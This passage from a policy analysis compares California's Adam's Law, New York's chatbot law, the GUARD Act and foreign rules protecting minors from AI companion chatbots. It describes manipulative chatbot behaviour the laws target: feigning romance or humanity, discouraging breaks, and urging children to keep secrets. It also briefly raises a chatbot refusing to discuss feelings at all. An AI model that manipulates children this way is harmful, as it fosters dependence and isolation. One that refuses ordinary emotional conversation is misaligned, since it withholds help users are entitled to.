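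Adam's Law also leaves a gap in California's protections for children. It deletes SB 243's duties to known minors, presumably at the start of 2027, since most California laws take effect on 1 January. The replacement duties start on 1 July. Read literally, the law will require companies to determine which users are children six months before they have to treat those children any differently.

### Does it cover every feature a child can reach?

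SB 243 applies to chatbots that give human-like responses and can meet a user's social needs, including by sustaining a relationship over many conversations, according to Skadden's *New California ‘Companion Chatbot’ Law Imposes Disclosure, Safety Protocol and Annual Reporting* (2025). It excludes customer service bots, some voice assistants and video game characters that mostly stick to the game. Adam's Law uses the same definition. A general assistant such as ChatGPT probably fits it, but a feature like Character.AI's Stories, in which a child mostly picks from choices, might not.

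New York's definition is broader, covering any generative AI that takes natural language and gives "ongoing, adaptive responses". It exempts tools for customer service, research or technical help only if they can't respond on other subjects. *Google is helping write AI chatbot safety laws* (McQue, 2026) reports that technology companies have pushed for wording in chatbot safety laws that would exempt some of their key products.

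Where the laws do apply, they reach behaviour that no word filter could catch. Adam's Law requires reasonable measures to stop a chatbot from doing 14 kinds of thing with a child, including:

- expressing romantic interest, or claiming to be human or to have feelings;
- discouraging breaks, or suggesting that the child needs to come back often;
- discouraging the child from taking a safety worry to a suitable adult;
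- encouraging the child to hide how much they use it.

The second item covers many of the clingy replies to goodbyes that Harvard Business School researchers found on companion apps. The last two cover the secrecy stage of grooming. By default, the law also requires companies to turn off notifications and most memory of past conversations, and to limit children to an hour at a time and two hours a day across all of a company's companion chatbots. Only a parent can change these defaults, and they apply even if no parent links an account, so unlike Meta's and OpenAI's parental controls, they protect children whose parents aren't paying attention.

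New York bans 12 features outright. Some are plainly harmful, such as promoting self-harm or encouraging secrecy. Others are part of ordinary conversation, such as flattery, personal opinions and unprompted questions about feelings. The first draft, New York State Senate's *S. 9051* (2026), would have banned chatbots from calling themselves "I". The final version drops that ban but still stops chatbots from presenting themselves to minors as human characters. That would rule out most of Character.AI, and a chatbot playing a teenager's crush so the teenager can practice asking them out.

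New York and California treat chatbot memory differently. In New York, a chatbot can't use anything a minor said about their health or private life more than 12 hours earlier. This stops it from exploiting what a child has confided, but it could also stop it from connecting one suicidal remark with another made the week before. In Juliana Peralta's case, repetition was reportedly the warning sign. New York's law doesn't make clear whether a separate monitoring program could still count such remarks. California avoids the problem by exempting information needed to keep the child safe.

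### What happens in a crisis

Under Adam's Law, if a company decides that there is a credible and imminent threat of self-harm, it must notify a parent whose account is linked to the child's, give the child a quick way to reach a crisis line, or do both. A company can therefore comply by showing the child a crisis-line button, without alerting a parent. Several news reports, including Lecher (2026), *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*, said instead that the law requires companies to alert parents when a chatbot detects a threat of self-harm.

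One reason for the choice is that telling a parent can be dangerous when the trouble is at home. But a child can ignore a button. A company has a clear duty to try to reach a parent only once it knows that a child has died or seriously harmed themselves because of the conversations. It must then keep the records for at least three years, which should help families who sue.

### Does anyone outside the company check the results?

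Adam's Law requires a company to assess the risks to children before it releases a new or substantially changed chatbot, and to take reasonable steps to reduce those it finds. An independent auditor must examine the company's compliance by 1 January 2029 and every two years afterwards, or sooner if a major change raises the risk. No American law imposed similar requirements on Habbo or MySpace.

Until 2032, however, the audits don't apply to companies with under $500 million in yearly revenue. Character.AI's revenue peaked at about $64 million a year. The law will therefore make OpenAI and Meta hire auditors while exempting most specialist companion makers, whose products have been among the worst in tests.

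The audits also reveal less than they could. The auditor reports on whether the company has followed suitable policies, and describes the tests behind them, but doesn't have to talk to the chatbot. The full report is confidential, and the public sees only a high-level summary on the company's own website. Earlier drafts collected by CalMatters (2026) would have required yearly audits, sent the reports to the attorney general, and had the attorney general publish an annual account of them. The final version lets the attorney general ask for a full report only "for cause". A few dozen teen-persona tests a year, with published results, would cost little and give parents more information.

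New York's law does not require audits and relies on the attorney general, who must run a website for complaints and can ask a court to make a company destroy unlawfully obtained data and any algorithm trained on it. The first draft also let injured people sue, and it presumed that a chatbot that had encouraged self-harm had contributed to it. The final law lets only the attorney general sue, so families depend on that office's time and priorities.

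Families in California can sue under the new law only if they show actual harm, and emotional harm must amount to serious distress. They can't sue under it over a failed age check, so a child who passed for an adult would have to rely on other laws, as families did before.

### A reason to shut children out

Under Adam's Law, a company that bars minors is exempt from most of these duties. It must still establish users' ages and publish a short description of how it does so, but it doesn't need a risk assessment, an audit or the child settings.

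A small companion company may now find it cheapest to ban everyone under 18, much as COPPA gave general-audience services a reason to ban children under 13. The ban will protect children whose phones report their true age, but those whose phones report an adult's age will get the adult product. The legislature could reduce the incentive to ban minors by requiring companies that do so to test how many still get in.

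### Does it bind a new owner?

Both states define an operator as whoever provides a chatbot to people in the state, so a buyer takes on the duties as soon as it runs the service, whatever the sale contract says. This addresses part of the complaint the states made in Character.AI's bankruptcy, where the company's promises could lapse with the sale.

New York goes further than California. Its definition of an operator includes affiliates and beneficial owners that provide the chatbot. A court must also make affiliated companies share liability if they arranged their structure to avoid it and that structure would stop the state from recovering money. This could matter for a buyer like Smirks and Pangs, which was a day old when Character.AI's maker selected it, although an investor might argue that it doesn't provide the chatbot.

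Neither law requires companies to keep protections that go beyond its own requirements. A new owner of Character.AI could let Californian teenagers use open-ended chat again, with time limits and the other required safeguards. To do the same in New York, it would have to remove most of what makes the characters appealing. Adam's Law also forbids companies to sell the personal information of children who use their chatbots, but only from July 2027, probably months after the Character.AI sale closes.

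A small company may also be unable to pay a large fine. If an eighth of Character.AI's 2.1 million declared American minors were in California, a negligent violation affecting them all could cost up to $1.3 billion at $5,000 each, more than 50 times the cash bid for the app. Penalties on this scale may deter Meta but not a failing start-up with little left to lose.

### Congress and the Federal Trade Commission

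The GUARD Act, a Senate bill from Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, would ban AI companions for minors. It would also impose criminal penalties on companies whose chatbots engage in sexually explicit conduct with minors or solicit them to harm themselves, according to Hawley's office (*Senator Hawley’s GUARD Act to Protect Kids from AI Chatbots Passes Committee*, 2026). The Senate Judiciary Committee passed the bill unanimously on 30 April 2026. The campaign group Tech Oversight (2026) notes that states could still pass their own protections.

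As Connecticut's attorney general, Senator Blumenthal pressed MySpace to verify ages. At the committee's session, he said Congress had learned it couldn't rely on social media to regulate itself, according to his office. The bill requires age verification, so it would pass the first of the four tests.

The bill has not become law. It went onto the Senate's calendar in May without a floor vote (Bill Sponsor, 2026). In June the House passed its own package of online safety measures, which differs from the Senate's versions (PYMNTS, *House Passes Bipartisan Children's Online Safety Package, but Senate Divide Clouds Prospects*, 2026). Several senators have called the House package "toothless" (Law360, *Senate Version Of Kids' Online Safety Legislation Clears Panel*).

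The Federal Trade Commission opened an inquiry into companion chatbots in September 2025. It ordered Alphabet, Character Technologies, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI to explain how they test their chatbots for harm to children, how they enforce age limits and how they make money from engagement. The Commission can demand this information without accusing anyone of breaking the law. Such studies often take years, and the orders didn't make any company change its product. CBS News' *FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks* (2026) covers a separate, wider investigation of AI risks.

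### Britain and Australia

Britain's Online Safety Act requires services to assess the risks to children and act on them. It applies to Character.AI because users can share the characters they make. But the Act leaves out some chatbots that people use alone, so a child's most private conversations may fall outside it, and an app can avoid it by offering fewer features. In February 2026 the government said it would extend the Act's duties on illegal content to all chatbots. Those duties would not cover most emotional manipulation, because it is legal.

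Australia's codes have covered AI companions since March 2026. Industry groups drafted them, and the regulator, eSafety, registered them. A service that can produce sexual or self-harm material must keep it from children, and asking users to state their age is not enough. This age rule is stronger than California's, but the codes regulate content, so a chatbot that pleads with a child not to leave could still comply. eSafety can also demand answers from companies, and in October 2025 it sent legal notices asking four AI companion companies, including Character Technologies, how they protect children.

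The American cases so far are little evidence of how the companion laws will work, because the states have sued mainly under general consumer protection law. Most of the strictest new duties haven't taken effect yet.

### Four objections

Free speech is the most likely ground for a court challenge. In 2011 the Supreme Court struck down a California law against selling violent video games to minors, because children have speech rights too. In 2025 it upheld a Texas law requiring age checks on pornography sites, so rules on sexual content look fairly safe. New York's bans on flattery and personal opinions are much more vulnerable, partly because they are vague. Justine Gluck, an analyst at the Future of Privacy Forum, told LaCasse that it is unclear where "ordinary conversational responsiveness ends and prohibited behavior begins". The states can reply that they are regulating a product's design,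 and Judge Conway's early ruling in Megan Garcia's case partly supports that argument.

Privacy is harder to reconcile with a strong age check. The Business Council of New York State, the state's main business lobby, complains in *S.9051 (Gonzalez) / A.10379A (Bores)* that an earlier draft of the bill in effect required age checks for everyone. That is largely true of the final law too, unless a company removes the restricted features for all its users. New York limits the harm to privacy by requiring companies to delete age data immediately, with narrow exceptions, and to offer an alternative to identity documents. California's signal reveals only an age bracket, which protects privacy better but makes a false age harder to catch.

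Isolated teenagers may lose support they value. The GUARD Act would take companions away from all of them, including those who can practise talking about their sexuality or panic attacks only with a chatbot. Adam's Law lets them keep a version designed to encourage less attachment, which fits the evidence better, since nothing suggests that the benefits depend on flattery or romance. But one of the 14 restrictions concerns encouraging users to rely on the chatbot for emotional support, and a cautious company might make it refuse to discuss feelings at all. The Business Council also argued that restrictions would hurt poorer students who use AI in place of a tutor. They would if companies withdrew their products, but tutoring doesn't require a chatbot to pretend to be human.

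Teenagers may also move to apps that ignore the rules. California's two-hour limit applies to each company separately, so a teenager who reaches it on ChatGPT can open another app. A law covering every company in a state should still lead fewer teenagers to switch than one company acting alone, which is why OpenAI asked for industry-wide rules and supported Adam's Law. But a state law can't easily reach a small foreign app or a model that a teenager runs on a home computer. In *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, a paper from the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, Ambrose (2026) warns that nearly 100 state bills could produce a confusing patchwork. Ambrose prefers parental controls, industry standards and narrow safeguards, and dismisses age verification as an ineffective idea copied from social media. That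 criticism is fair when users only have to type in a birth date, but parental controls have also done little for children whose parents don't use them.

### A list of rules or a duty of care?

An earlier draft of Adam's Law included a general duty of care, which would have required companies to ensure that their chatbots did not pose an unreasonable risk of certain harms to minors. The legislature removed that duty and punitive damages but kept the risk assessments and the list of 14 behaviours. The California Chamber of Commerce and other industry groups had opposed the bill, according to an analysis by the California Legislature.

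With a list of required safety features, companies know what to do and prosecutors have something definite to prove. But like a block-list filter, a list covers only the dangers its drafters thought of. Habbo in 2012 had chat filters, moderators and a way to report other users, so it could have satisfied such a list. The list would probably not have addressed its worst design flaws, such as letting strangers offer gifts to new users within minutes. A duty of care would have covered them, because anyone who spent an hour on the site could have foreseen the danger.

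The duty has drawbacks too. Companies can't be sure in advance what is reasonable, so a cautious one may shut children out, and courts usually decide the question only after a child has been hurt. A strict list can be just as unpredictable when software writes the replies. Suppose a chatbot sends a million replies a day to minors in New York and one in 100,000 contains banned flattery. If a court counted each of those ten replies as a violation, they could cost the company $250,000 a day, or about $91 million a year. Adam's Law is more workable here because it requires reasonable measures rather than perfect replies.

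New York's attorney general can partly fill the gaps in the state's list by adding features that simulate companionship or deceive minors. California's risk assessments work partly like a duty of care, because a company must reduce the risks it identifies even if they aren't among the 14. But each company identifies its own risks, and smaller companies won't face an auditor until 2032. A narrow duty of care would fill that gap if it covered only serious and foreseeable harm and treated the listed measures as evidence of reasonable care, but not as a complete defence.
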